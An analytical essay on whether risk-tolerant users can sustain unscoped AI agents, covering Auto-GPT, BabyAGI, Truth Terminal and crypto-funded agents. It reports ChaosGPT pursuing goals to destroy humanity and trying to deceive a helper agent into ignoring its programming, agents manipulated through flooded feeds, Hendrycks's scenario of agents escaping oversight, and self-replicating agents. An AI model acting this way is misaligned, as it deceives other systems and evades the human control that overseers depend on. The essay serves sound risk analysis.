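# Whether a minority of risk-tolerant users is enough to sustain highly autonomous AI agents

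## The argument that a small group of users is enough

An AI agent is a language model (a system that takes in and produces text, like the one behind ChatGPT) run in a loop with tools, so that it takes actions instead of only answering. A user gives it a goal, and the model writes the next step, such as a web search, a computer command or a payment. Ordinary software carries out that step and returns the result to the model, which writes the next one. The loop stops when the model reports that the job is finished, the money runs out, or somebody stops it.

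Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition of an AI agent. Among the leading companies, OpenAI emphasizes completing tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes the model's control over its own process and its use of tools. A program that sorts holiday photographs and one that trades its owner's savings can both count as agents, and they differ mostly in the limits their owners have set.

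Limits on AI agents take two main forms. An approval step makes the agent wait for a human to allow its next action. Scope restricts what the agent may touch, spend or do, for example to one folder and fifty dollars, with no outgoing email. An unscoped agent has broad permissions and few or no such limits. Most companies and consumers presumably want agents that stay within a task and stop when told to, and some people see this demand as a reason for optimism about AI risk. The counterargument is that hobbyists, crypto projects, criminals and people running models on their own machines want more autonomous agents, and that this minority (the niche, for short) may be enough to sustain them.

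### What buyers want

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), written before today's agents existed, lists gaps in the standard argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence. One step of that argument holds that economic pressure will produce strongly goal-directed systems, because people pay for machines that get things done. Grace answers from the demand side that economic pressure also works against strong goal-directedness. Her extreme case is the utility maximiser, which always does whatever scores best on a single measure of outcomes and therefore has a reason to grab any resource that would help. Few buyers can write down exactly what they want, so a maximiser would keep surprising them in ways that cost them money. She expects the best-selling systems to be what she calls weak pseudo-agents, which bring about the desired result in ordinary circumstances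 without looking for strange new ways to achieve it. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

She adds that a buyer who cannot check a system's values takes a risk in using it even if it is harmless, and that this risk makes every highly agentic product less attractive.

Grace was writing about the goals of superhuman systems, not permission settings in software, so her argument applies to scope only by analogy. The analogy is fair, though, because the same fear of damaging surprises leads companies to restrict what their agents can do. She also makes two important concessions. First, some side effects fall on people other than the buyer, so the market will probably supply more agency than is good for society. Second, the world she sketches in which this part of the risk argument fails still contains a few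 things at least as agentic as humans, although they are just "a small part of the economy".

The economist Tyler Cowen argues in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) that people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, so AIs will evolve to please, at least for a while. He wonders in a parenthesis whether some people might choose ruthless ones, and answers that we do not *all* seek to hire ruthless employees. That is true, but it does not rule out that some people would choose ruthless AIs.

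Cowen was replying to Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) starts from the premise that natural selection operates on anything, living or not, if individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three conditions. He then tells a story, which he labels speculative, about which agents spread. Companies begin by checking their agents' work carefully. After months without a correction, they drop the checks to save money. Next they hand over vague, open-ended tasks, because telling an agent to devise a new marketing campaign is quicker than describing the campaign. Such tasks require freedom to act, so the agents get access to bank accounts, control over other AIs and the power to hire and fire. Companies that hold back are outcompeted. Hendrycks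 also argues that an agent told not to get caught breaking the law will generally do better than one told never to break it, because it has more options.

Hendrycks accounts for demand by putting usefulness to the user first in his list of traits that help an AI spread, then merely appearing useful. His argument is weaker where it moves from selection to selfishness. *The selfish machine*, a reply to his paper, grants that AI systems meet the three conditions for selection but argues that these are minimal and allow a wide range of outcomes. A dog kennel meets them too, and the breeder's choices produce tame dogs, so the outcome depends heavily on who does the selecting.

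Hendrycks expects competition to push ordinary companies into giving up control, while Grace expects them to refuse because control is part of what they are paying for. A niche of risk-tolerant users is needed to explain where unscoped agents come from only if Grace is right. Hendrycks spends only a sentence or two on that possibility, saying that even if some developers act responsibly, others will build the selfish systems anyway.

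### The minority reply

Set out as premises, the reply runs as follows.

1. People differ in how much risk they accept, and some fraction of them will run unscoped agents even if most never would.
2. That fraction can get hold of a capable model, a machine to run it on and a way of paying for things without asking the majority.
3. Somebody covers the running costs: the users themselves, investors, victims, or the agent out of its own earnings.
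4. No choke point stops enough of them. (A choke point is a service a deployment depends on, such as a model provider, host or payment processor, that can cut it off.)
5. A small number of unscoped agents can do harm, or change what other people build, out of proportion to their number.

Therefore, even if Grace is right about what most buyers prefer, their preferences do not determine whether unscoped agents exist or how much trouble those agents cause.

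This argument does not depend on evolution, competition between companies, or selfish machines. It is also compatible with nearly everything Grace says, since it requires only a small part of the economy.

Some of the premises are more certain than others. Premise 1 is close to certain. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes several kinds of people who might deliberately release unrestrained agents: those who want to do harm, those who believe on principle that AI development should go as fast as possible, and those who have grown attached to an AI companion and think it deserves its freedom. Others might do it out of curiosity or in the hope of getting rich, and they are probably more numerous. Premises 2 and 4 depend largely on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission, and on how much worse those models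 are than the ones a provider can switch off. Premise 3 is about money and can be assessed case by case. The argument depends most on premise 5, which is also the easiest to assert without evidence.

### Three meanings of "enough"

People who say that a small group of users is enough may mean any of three things, and evidence for one can give almost no support to another.

The most modest claim is that some unscoped agents will exist. One well-documented deployment is enough to prove it, provided that someone can confirm from the logs or an outside investigation that the agent really lacked limits. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defends roughly this claim when it says that centralised control by cloud companies, platforms or governments "affects prevalence, not existence". The claim is very likely correct, but it would hold even if there were only a handful of such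 agents and all of them lost money.

A stronger claim is that these agents persist, meaning that the niche keeps unscoped agents running without money from mainstream customers, as a tiny number of buyers once kept spam going. Supporting this claim requires months of financial evidence showing who paid for the model and the server, and what happened when the first enthusiast got bored. The agent need not be self-funding (earning enough to cover its running costs), because people spend money on hobbies for decades without expecting any of it back. Nor does any single agent have to last, if new ones start as fast as old ones stop. But training a leading model costs far more than hobbyists could raise, so in almost every case the niche depends on models that other people paid to build, and "without mainstream money" can only sensibly refer to running costs.

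Influence is the claim that the niche helps decide which agents everyone ends up with. For example, a large company might copy a feature from a reckless hobby project and make it a default setting two years later. Showing this requires evidence linking the project to the product, such as dates, shared code or developers' accounts of where they got the idea, and some reason to think the company would not have developed the feature independently. The second requirement is hard to meet because Hendrycks's account predicts that ordinary competition would produce the same feature. Influence can also reduce autonomy, if a public disaster in the niche makes everyone else tighten their limits. It does not depend on persistence, since a project that ends after three months may still have been copied.

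### Three properties that go by the name of autonomy

"Autonomous", like "enough", is hard to define. Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy, the capacity to operate without outside guidance, as a separate dimension from goal-directed behaviour. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They also argue that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy independently of its capability.

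An agent can have no approval step, no scope, or an open-ended goal, meaning one that never counts as finished. The argument about the niche requires treating these three properties separately. The four agents in this table are invented but fairly ordinary.

| Agent | Must a human approve each action? | Scope | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight program that repairs failing software tests | No | One project's code | Ends when the tests pass |
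| Assistant with its owner's email, files and bank login | Yes | Almost none | Ends with each errand |
| Trading program with a capped account | No | One account, a fixed list of assets | Open-ended: make money |
| Agent with its own money and server, told to make more | No | Almost none | Open-ended: make money |

Newspapers could describe all four as autonomous, but only the last has all three properties. Hendrycks's imaginary companies arrive at it after they drop oversight, then loosen the goal, then give it access to the bank account.

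Of the three, a missing approval step is the weakest evidence that an agent belongs to the niche, because mainstream users have been giving up approvals on their own. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports figures that Anthropic published on the use of its models, mainly through its programming agent Claude Code. The approval rate was 93%. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. According to the blog post *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), Anthropic then announced that from 14 August 2026 new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team accounts would by default use a separate automatic classifier to check whether each action is destructive, irreversible or unauthorised.

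*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the underlying problem as approval fatigue, in which people who see the same prompt often enough stop reading it. But it also cites Anthropic data showing that experienced users approve more automatically and interrupt the agent more often, so some of the oversight has moved from before the action to during it.

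A high approval rate may mean that reviewers are careless or that the agent is usually right. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests distinguishing the two by measuring how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they catch wrong proposals that a tester has planted and blocked from taking effect. If reviewers are approving proposals without properly checking them, the agent has more autonomy than its settings indicate.

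An agent can belong to the niche even if its owner is asked to approve each action, when the owner clicks "yes" to everything. Turning off the prompts is also not enough to place an agent in the niche, since a programmer who does so may still confine the agent to one project and use a classifier to monitor it. Each case from 2023 to late 2026 therefore needs to be checked against all three properties: whether a human really had to allow the next action, what the agent could access or spend, and whether its goal had an end.

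### When one actor suffices

The best-developed argument that a few unusual people can matter more than everyone else's good sense is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is about technology in general. Bostrom imagines a world with different physics, where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Only a tiny fraction of people would want to, out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity, but in a population of billions that is still many people. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for those who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. A world has a "Type-1 vulnerability" when some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that this residual makes devastation extremely likely. Bostrom leaves open whether any such technology will be invented.

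The amount of harm a single success does is decisive, as two of his examples show. In the first, five semi-skilled people working for a year could build one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. That would be dreadful, but most cities would probably survive, and he doubts that it would count as a Type-1 vulnerability. In the second, the same five people could use the year to produce a germ that kills billions from a single release. Civilisation would then probably end within a few years, even though the number of people willing to try is the same.

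Bostrom also explains why persuasion would do little. He estimates that halving the residual might cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, because the number of destructive people a given technology would require is unknown and could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Halving the group helps only if the required number falls between the new size and the old one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the uncertainty spans three to six orders, halving makes a difference in roughly 5 to 10% of cases, which matches his estimate.

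He contrasts this with a Type-2b vulnerability, in which many people each do slight damage. His example is a worse version of global warming. If only a small fraction of people drove, there would be no problem, so the outcome in such cases depends on what most people want.

The analogy with AI agents holds for premise 1, since a large and varied population will contain somebody willing to run nearly anything. It would also hold for premise 5 if one unscoped agent could do enormous damage by succeeding once, or could copy itself. An agent that wipes its owner's files or empties one stranger's account falls far short of that. Thousands of such accidents would be a serious nuisance, but the total damage would depend on how many people ran such agents, and so on popular demand.

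The analogy with Bostrom's argument fails in two other ways. His residual consists of people whom punishment does not deter, whereas most risk-tolerant users are probably after money or amusement. That makes them much more numerous than the residual, but also easier to discourage with a higher bill or a suspended account. The glass, metal and batteries in Bostrom's thought experiment are available everywhere, while an agent needs a model and a computer, often rented from a company that can refuse. Open-weight models reduce this second difference but do not eliminate it.

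### Whether rarity implies insignificance

Qu and colleagues describe a hypothetical "self-sovereign" agent that earns enough to pay for its own operation, moves or copies itself between computers and adapts when conditions change, all without needing a human. In section 7.5, they address the objection that such agents, even if they emerge, will stay too rare to matter. They argue that systems that are hard to shut down, pay for themselves and replicate can have an impact out of proportion to their number. They cite early malware, botnets and blockchain systems as examples of technologies that looked fringe at first but had lasting effects.

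The reply is logically sound, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. It depends on three properties that, by the paper's own account, no existing agent fully combines. The paper accepts that earning enough to cover costs is a real obstacle for now and helps explain why fully self-sovereign agents are absent. The precedents are also odd examples of rarity. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under common control, so it may have few controllers but it has many machines, and blockchain systems are no longer fringe. Both precedents show that something rare can become common or can control things that are common, not that it can stay rare and still matter.

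To cause more serious incidents than the mainstream, a small niche has to do harm far out of proportion to its size. If the niche runs 1% of a million agents, it has 10,000 and the mainstream has 990,000. If one mainstream agent in 10,000 causes a serious incident each year, the mainstream produces 99 incidents. The niche produces more than that only if its agents cause incidents at over 99 times the mainstream rate, or about one agent in a hundred each year. In general, if the niche runs a share *s* of all agents, its incident rate has to be more than (1 − *s*)/*s* times the mainstream rate. That multiple is 19 at a share of 5% and 999 at 0.1%. At a 1% share, 11 times the mainstream rate is enough for the niche to cause a tenth of all incidents.

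These numbers are invented, and whether 99 is a lot depends on who is in the niche. It seems high for careless hobbyists but may be trivial for criminals, since an agent set to commit fraud causes a serious incident whenever it succeeds.

The sum also treats all incidents as equally severe. If the average incident in the niche does ten times as much damage as one in the mainstream, the niche causes more total harm once its incident rate is 9.9 times as high. If it does a hundred times as much damage, the niche causes more total harm even at equal rates. Bostrom's germ is the extreme case, where one incident does more harm than all the others combined and rates hardly matter. The sum also leaves out replication, because it holds the niche at 1%. If unscoped agents made copies faster than anyone could take them down, and their number doubled seven times relative to the mainstream, that 1% would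 become 56%.

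## Auto-GPT, BabyAGI and ChaosGPT: the first self-directed agents, 2023

OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023. By the end of the month, two people outside the large AI companies had published free programs that let GPT-4 work through a task on its own. *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) describes how both programs began. Toran Bruce Richards, the Edinburgh-based founder of the software company Significant Gravitas, released Auto-GPT on 30 March. Yohei Nakajima, a partner at the venture capital firm Untapped Capital, created BabyAGI after noticing people using ChatGPT as a "co-founder" for their startups and wondering whether GPT-4 could run the whole company.

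A friend jokingly named the program BabyAGI, after artificial general intelligence. Nakajima decided only later that it was better at working through a list of tasks than at founding a company. He told Kahn that he was mainly an investor and had not expected other developers to run his code.

### How the loops worked

Suppose a user wants a comparison of five electric kettles, saved as a file. Auto-GPT would handle the job roughly like this.

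1. The user types in the goal.
2. The program sends GPT-4 the goal, a list of available commands and a record of what has happened so far. GPT-4 replies with its reasoning, a plan and one command, such as a web search for kettle reviews.
3. The program shows the command to the user and waits.
4. If the user agrees, the program carries out the command.
5. The program saves the result in its memory and includes it in the next message to GPT-4.
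6. GPT-4 picks another command, perhaps to open one of the reviews, and the cycle repeats until it reports that the file is finished.

The third step is user approval. PyPI's *Auto-GPT*, a page in a public library of Python software, gives the instructions for version 0.2.2, from April 2023. A user could type "y" to allow one command, "n" to quit, or a sentence of feedback. Typing "y" followed by a number allowed that many commands in a row, so people could approve commands in bulk almost from the start.

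Continuous mode removed the approval step. The user switched it on by adding one word to the start command, and Auto-GPT then ran until it finished or someone pressed Ctrl+C. The instructions recommended against using the mode and warned that the agent might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". Richards thought human supervision should remain essential, according to DirectIndustry (2023).

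Continuous mode did not change the agent's scope, which depended on the computer and accounts the user connected. The instructions suggested doing sensitive work in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps mistakes away from the real one, but users could ignore that advice.

BabyAGI kept a to-do list. According to Belcic and Stryker's *What is BabyAGI?*, the model carried out a task, and the program stored the result in a vector database, which finds text by similarity of meaning. The model then used the result to propose new tasks and reorder the list. VIPS's *BabyAGI* puts the program at about 150 lines of code.

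Nakajima's first version, though, didn't carry out any of the tasks on its list. The *BabyAGI User Guide* from LangChain, a toolkit for linking model calls together, says the program can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". Given the task of emailing a kettle manufacturer, it would write some text about the email and move on. It ran in a loop as an agent does but had no tools, so strictly speaking it became an AI agent only when other developers, including the LangChain team, gave it ways to act on the internet.

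Auto-GPT and BabyAGI were free, but users paid the running costs because OpenAI charged for every call to its models. Auto-GPT would not work without a paid OpenAI account, and OpenAI could cut off nearly all users of the two programs. The investor Nathan Benaich told Kahn that free models as capable as GPT-4 might one day remove that dependence.

### ChaosGPT

According to Know Your Meme, a Twitter account called @chaos_gpt posted its first tweet on 5 April 2023, six days after Auto-GPT's release. An anonymous user had modified Auto-GPT, switched on continuous mode and given the agent five goals. Inquirer's *ChaosGPT 'Wants To Destroy Humanity'* lists the first four as destroying humanity, establishing global dominance, causing chaos and destruction, and controlling humanity through manipulation. The fifth was to attain immortality. The user also told the agent to act as a "destructive,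 power-hungry, manipulative AI", as quoted by The Decoder.

Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* describes a video of the run, in which the agent responded to these instructions by searching Google for the most destructive weapons available. It found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It then decided to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons.

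Next, ChaosGPT started a second agent, running on OpenAI's older model GPT-3.5, to research deadly weapons. The second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT planned to deceive it and told it to ignore its programming. When that failed, ChaosGPT went back to Googling, and the video ended. When Vice last looked, the agent's only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

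The Decoder reports that ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5, the same model as its helper. If so, OpenAI's training against harmful requests apparently led the model to refuse a plain request for weapons research, but didn't stop it from playing the villain who made that request.

The operator was probably joking or making a point, since someone who sincerely wanted to end humanity would be unlikely to post the attempt on YouTube. The model receives the same instructions either way, but a joker would presumably stop the agent if it started to make progress. The episode shows that somebody will enter a destructive goal almost as soon as a tool accepts one. This happened less than a week after Richards released his general-purpose program.

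### Stars and users

Most of the early experiments were tamer. Kahn found people using BabyAGI to look for sales prospects and Auto-GPT to research products and prepare for podcasts. Others had versions that wrote and tested software. DirectIndustry mentions a recipe book and traders trying Auto-GPT on cryptocurrency. These examples show that people tried the programs, but not how many did or whether they were still using them a month later.

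People usually cite Auto-GPT's stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, as evidence of its popularity. Any account holder can star a project, to bookmark it or show approval, without running it. Auto-GPT had 178,271 stars on 4 September 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. Star History's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* listed about 183,400 on 14 April 2026, and Trendshift's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* listed 188,200 on 27 November 2026. BabyAGI had 22,298 in mid-2026, according to What's Trending in AI's *BabyAGI*.

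These totals reflect early excitement more than later use. Auto-GPT gained an average of almost 200 stars a day between 16 March 2023, when its repository was created, and September 2025. In the 61 days to 27 November 2026 it gained 826, or fewer than 14 a day, and these recent stars are for a quite different product that the repository now holds. GitHub also shows 46,800 forks, which are copies that people make under their own accounts. Forks are slightly better evidence of use, but many people make one and never run it.

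ChaosGPT has one known operator, though its video received over 119,000 views in a week, according to Know Your Meme.

### Why the agents got stuck

*Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), the report of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the early agents as carrying on until they achieved the goal or, "far more often", got stuck. Even a year later, when the workshop's organisers told an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library in Washington, it got both the title and the location wrong. In earlier trials it had succeeded completely once and got only the book right once.

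IBM's *What is AutoGPT?* says the program can get distracted, act on its own hallucinations (false statements that the model produces as if they were true) and fail to finish tasks. These problems were partly due to limited memory. A model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, so on a long job the program has to leave things out or retrieve them from storage. If it doesn't retrieve the record that the agent has already searched for kettle reviews, the model may well propose the search again. The model may also build the rest of the plan on a hallucination that the program retrieves.

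Small errors also add up quickly. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the job, its chance of finishing *n* steps is *pⁿ*. At 95% per step, its chance of finishing a 50-step task is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Length it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 13 or 14 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 69 steps |
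| 99.9% | 95% | 693 steps |

The calculation is crude because it assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. A good agent notices when it has opened the wrong page and goes back. But an agent can also do worse than the formula predicts, since a false "fact" in its memory makes later mistakes more likely.

Unreliability also made the agents expensive. With an 8% chance of success, a user needs 13 attempts on average to finish a job. If the user notices each failure only after the full 50 steps, the job takes 650 steps, and OpenAI charges for all of them. Stopping each attempt at its first mistake would reduce the total to about 240. Auto-GPT's instructions called it "quite expensive to run" and told users to set spending limits. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Kahn that the most immediate risk of these agents was accidentally running up large charges.

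Later measurements show how limited GPT-4 was as an agent. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures tasks by how long they take skilled people and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and Anthropic's much later Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. METR's March 2026 correction, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. That could bring Opus 4.5 down to 256 minutes, still 73 times GPT-4's figure.

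Under the simple formula, a 73-fold longer horizon means a failure rate per step about 73 times lower, so an agent that had been getting 95% of steps right would have to get about 99.93% right. The model that people were asking to run businesses in spring 2023 had a horizon of three and a half minutes.

### What became of the projects

Richards turned Auto-GPT into a company. Respan, a software vendor, says the team raised $12 million in October 2023, but a vendor's page is weak evidence for a funding figure. In September 2024, Richards announced a product in which customers design a workflow by joining "blocks", each of which does one thing, such as sending an email or calling a language model (*Introducing the AutoGPT Platform*, 2024). An "agent" on this platform need not use AI at all. He promised businesses "specific constraints that guarantee reliable and predictable task execution".

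The original program became AutoGPT Classic. A copy of its description in Hugging Face's *AutoGPT Classic* calls it an experiment that has "concluded its initial research phase" and warns of known security holes. By late 2026, AutoGPT's website was selling subscriptions to a team of "AI experts" that draft sales emails and articles for the customer to review. AutoGPT can also prepare transactions on Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service, but does not sign them.

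This is roughly what Grace's argument about demand predicts. When Richards needed paying customers, he offered them predictability. The newer agents have narrower jobs, and a human reviews the results. But the 2024 platform also makes them more independent in one respect, by letting them run indefinitely in the cloud and start work when an event triggers them.

Nakajima instead archived the original BabyAGI in September 2024 and replaced it with a framework for an agent that builds itself, on the theory that the best route to a general agent is "the simplest thing that can build itself". PyPI's *BabyAGI* says that he has never held a job as a developer and that nobody should use the framework in production. What's Trending in AI lists two contributors and a last change to the code on 31 January 2026. He had no customers to satisfy, so he could keep pursuing the more ambitious idea, but on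 a very small scale.

It is hard to tell whether either project changed what large companies built. Toner and colleagues credit them with showing that the gap between producing text and taking actions might be much smaller than people had assumed, and by mid-2024 many major AI companies were turning their chatbots into agents. But the startups Adept and Inflection, which had raised $415 million and $225 million by the time Kahn wrote, were already trying to build commercial AI assistants. Auto-GPT may have sped up the work, but the industry would probably have built agents anyway.

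Some users were willing to run highly autonomous agents before the agents were capable of much. Within a week of Auto-GPT's release, someone was running an agent with no approval step and the goal of destroying humanity, on a model that could barely get past a Google search. The harmlessness of the 2023 agents is therefore poor evidence that people wanted limits on them. It was mostly due to weak models and what OpenAI charged to use them, and both could change even if users' preferences didn't. However, none of the three projects provides a documented case of someone keeping an unscoped agent running for months, which would be needed to support the claim about persistence.

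## Truth Terminal and the agents funded by crypto tokens

The people who tried Auto-GPT and BabyAGI in 2023 paid for them with their own money. In 2024, cryptocurrency traders began funding some agents by buying digital coins that referred to them. Coin buyers don't need the agent to do anything for them, so they can fund projects that no ordinary customer would pay for. The practice took off largely by accident, after a bot on X (formerly Twitter) called Truth Terminal started posting about a joke religion.

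### A bot with a wallet

Truth Terminal came out of Infinite Backrooms, a project that Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin* describes as two AI models talking endlessly about the meaning of existence. The project's developer, Andy Ayrey, made the bot by fine-tuning (further training) Llama 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. According to Agnew's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he used about 500 megabytes of conversations with a modified version of Anthropic's Claude Opus. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) dates the bot's debut to 17 June 2024.

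Three weeks later, on 9 July, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address the bot had tweeted, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*. (A crypto wallet is software that holds the keys to digital currency. Its owner doesn't need a bank account.) Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, call the payment a grant, while Hu and colleagues call it an investment.

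The bot's religion centred on a vulgar internet meme from the late 1990s. In October an anonymous developer issued a coin based on it, called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, through Pump.fun, a website for creating memecoins, which are coins whose appeal rests on a joke. Truth Terminal endorsed GOAT and traders rushed to buy it. Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024) reports that GOAT's market capitalisation, the latest price multiplied by the number of coins, passed $300 million within six days of launch. Hu and colleagues put its peak at $1 billion, in December.

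Truth Terminal sold no work, and its money seems to have come from crypto users who sent it tokens. In mid-October its wallet held 1.93 million GOAT worth about $635,000, or roughly 0.2% of the coin's total value, and Arkham says that users had sent the tokens in. The Daily Dot also traced the money to donations from memecoin traders, who had an obvious interest in keeping the bot talking about their coin. By 20 October the agent was a millionaire, according to *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024). In the popular version of the story, the bot instead invented the coin and made itself rich. One viral post, which the blog amistrongeryet criticized in detail, even claimed that Andreessen had sent the bitcoin to help the bot escape.

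*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) found that the coins in a sample that included Truth Terminal's had fallen between 88% and 99% from their highs. A fall of that size from $1 billion would have left GOAT worth between $10 million and $120 million. The paper lists $17,485 under Truth Terminal's management on 30 November 2025, about 97% less than Arkham had counted in its wallet 13 months earlier, though withdrawals could account for part of the difference.

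An AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot own money or be held legally responsible for its actions. Hu and colleagues report that Ayrey considered setting up a charitable trust to hold the bot's assets, with a board of trustees to guide its development. This would have made oversight of the bot more formal at a time when its wealth had made oversight necessary.

### How much the bot decided

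Horowitz and Andreessen describe Truth Terminal as an autonomous chatbot that generates its content independently. Hu and colleagues go further and say it independently manages its X account and wallet.

Ayrey claims less independence for the bot than his admirers do. He told Agnew that he selects among the branches of text that the model produces, picks out the salient parts and works his way down "into branches of novelty". He also admitted, according to Protos, that the bot was semi-autonomous and often relied on human discretion. His account deserves more weight than theirs because he had every reason to make the bot sound more independent than it was. Nous Research, an AI group that helped build a rival bot and so had a reason to belittle this one, says that a human had to copy the model's output and post it by hand, and that Ayrey held the account's credentials and the wallet's private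 key.

Truth Terminal clearly had only one of the three properties of autonomy, an open-ended goal, since its posting had no end point. It needed approval to post, because Ayrey chose what went out. Its scope was also narrow, because it could only write text for one social media account and could not spend the money in "its" wallet unless Ayrey allowed it.

Ayrey's approval step was unusual, though, because he was looking for novelty, whereas a company's reviewer looks for mistakes to remove. His review may well have made the account stranger than the model would have been on its own. Text that a human had picked still helped push a worthless coin towards a billion-dollar valuation. Truth Terminal is therefore good evidence that an agent can attract money and attention with very little autonomy, but poor evidence that people were willing to let an agent run without limits.

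### Why a coin needs attention

A coin funds an agent when somebody sells coins to pay for the model and the server. Those coins come from the share of the supply that the operator kept or from fans who sent them to the agent's wallet. Their price depends on how many other people want them at the time.

On Virtuals Protocol, a platform for launching agents with their own coins, a coin's price at first follows a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price as people buy. As a simplified example, suppose the price in dollars is the number of coins sold divided by a million. Once a million coins have sold, the price is $1 and the market capitalisation is $1 million. But buyers paid an average of 50 cents per coin, or $500,000 in total. If they all sell back along the same curve, the first seller gets nearly $1 per coin and the last gets almost nothing. Before fees, the traders' gains and losses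 add up to zero.

The agent doesn't have to do anything useful at any stage. Early buyers profit only if more buyers arrive, and new buyers arrive when the agent is in the news. If an agent holds 1% of a coin with a total value of $10 million, an outrageous post that doubles the price earns it $100,000 on paper. It would have to sell many competent research reports to earn as much.

Yu and colleagues measured how far a coin's price could diverge from what its agent controlled. They divided each coin's peak value by the most money the agent's treasury had ever held. For established crypto lending and trading services, the equivalent ratio is below 1.

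| Agent | Peak value of its coin | Peak value of its treasury | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z / Eliza | $2.72 billion | $23.0 million | 118 |
| Vader AI | $143 million | $27,470 | about 5,200 |
| Axelrod | $22.7 million | $2,244 | about 10,100 |

The paper's text also puts Vader AI's ratio above 10,000, but its own figures give about half that. Buyers who valued Axelrod at $22.7 million can't have been paying for its skill at investing $2,244. Two of the three authors list the crypto investment firm Pantera Capital as an affiliation, and the third works for the blockchain company Ava Labs, so they would presumably have welcomed a more flattering result.

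A coin-funded agent benefits from *seeming* unconstrained because that attracts attention, whether or not a human approves every post. This incentive differs from the pressure Hendrycks describes, where companies loosen an agent's limits so that it gets more done.

### Agents from a kit

ElizaOS and Virtuals made it easy to produce more agents of this kind. ElizaOS is free, open-source software that became popular in October 2024 through ai16z, an investment collective named as a pun on a16z, Andreessen's firm. When a message comes in, the software adds context such as wallet balances and prices, the language model chooses from a list of possible actions, and a final step updates the agent's memory. Trading is an optional add-on, so some ElizaOS agents cannot trade. Virtuals offers a more managed service, in which a planning program assigns tasks to specialised worker programs. Its users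 had launched over 17,000 agents by September 2025.

Few of these agents seem to have worked as advertised. Yu and colleagues examined ten prominent investment agents, built on these two systems and others, and found that only three actively traded with pooled money. Two followed passive strategies such as moving deposits to earn interest, and five gave advice or ran simulated trades. Four of the ten had public wallet addresses, but even for those the researchers could not tell whether software or a person had started each transaction, because a blockchain records a wallet's trades but not who decided on them.

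Virtuals' team said that most agents on its platform were basic connections to existing services, with "not a ton that are advanced execution level". The ElizaOS team, which makes software for trading agents, said that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. These statements suggest that many coins attracted buyers with a promise of autonomy that nobody had kept.

Spore.fun is a more serious attempt. It builds on ElizaOS and lets agents breed new agents. Hu and colleagues explain that each agent starts by issuing its own coin through Pump.fun and depends on that coin to survive. A developer who worked on Spore.fun told them that the team had added a kill switch, so the server stops running an agent if its market capitalisation falls for two weeks.

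This arrangement comes close to meeting Hendrycks's conditions for natural selection, with speculators doing the selecting. They favour whatever holds up a coin's price, which might be charm, notoriety or a talent for starting rumours. The agents were also easy to fool. If an agent has to read its audience's messages to stay popular, anyone in that audience can try to manipulate it. Attackers filled one agent's Twitter feed with messages about another coin until it acted as though it owned that coin.

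According to its developers, a Spore.fun agent has no approval step and an open-ended goal, and it can post, issue a coin and reproduce. Its scope is broader than Truth Terminal's was, though far from unlimited, and the kill switch also allows the agent to be shut down.

### Giving up the keys

Nous Research and members of the crypto research group Flashbots built TEE_HEE in response to the doubts about Truth Terminal, so that outsiders could check that no human was writing the posts. They ran the agent inside a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Software in the enclave changed the passwords of an email account and an X account to ones the makers never saw, and created the key to a wallet. The chip then issued a signed certificate, which anyone could compare with the published code. From then on the agent posted every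 30 minutes.

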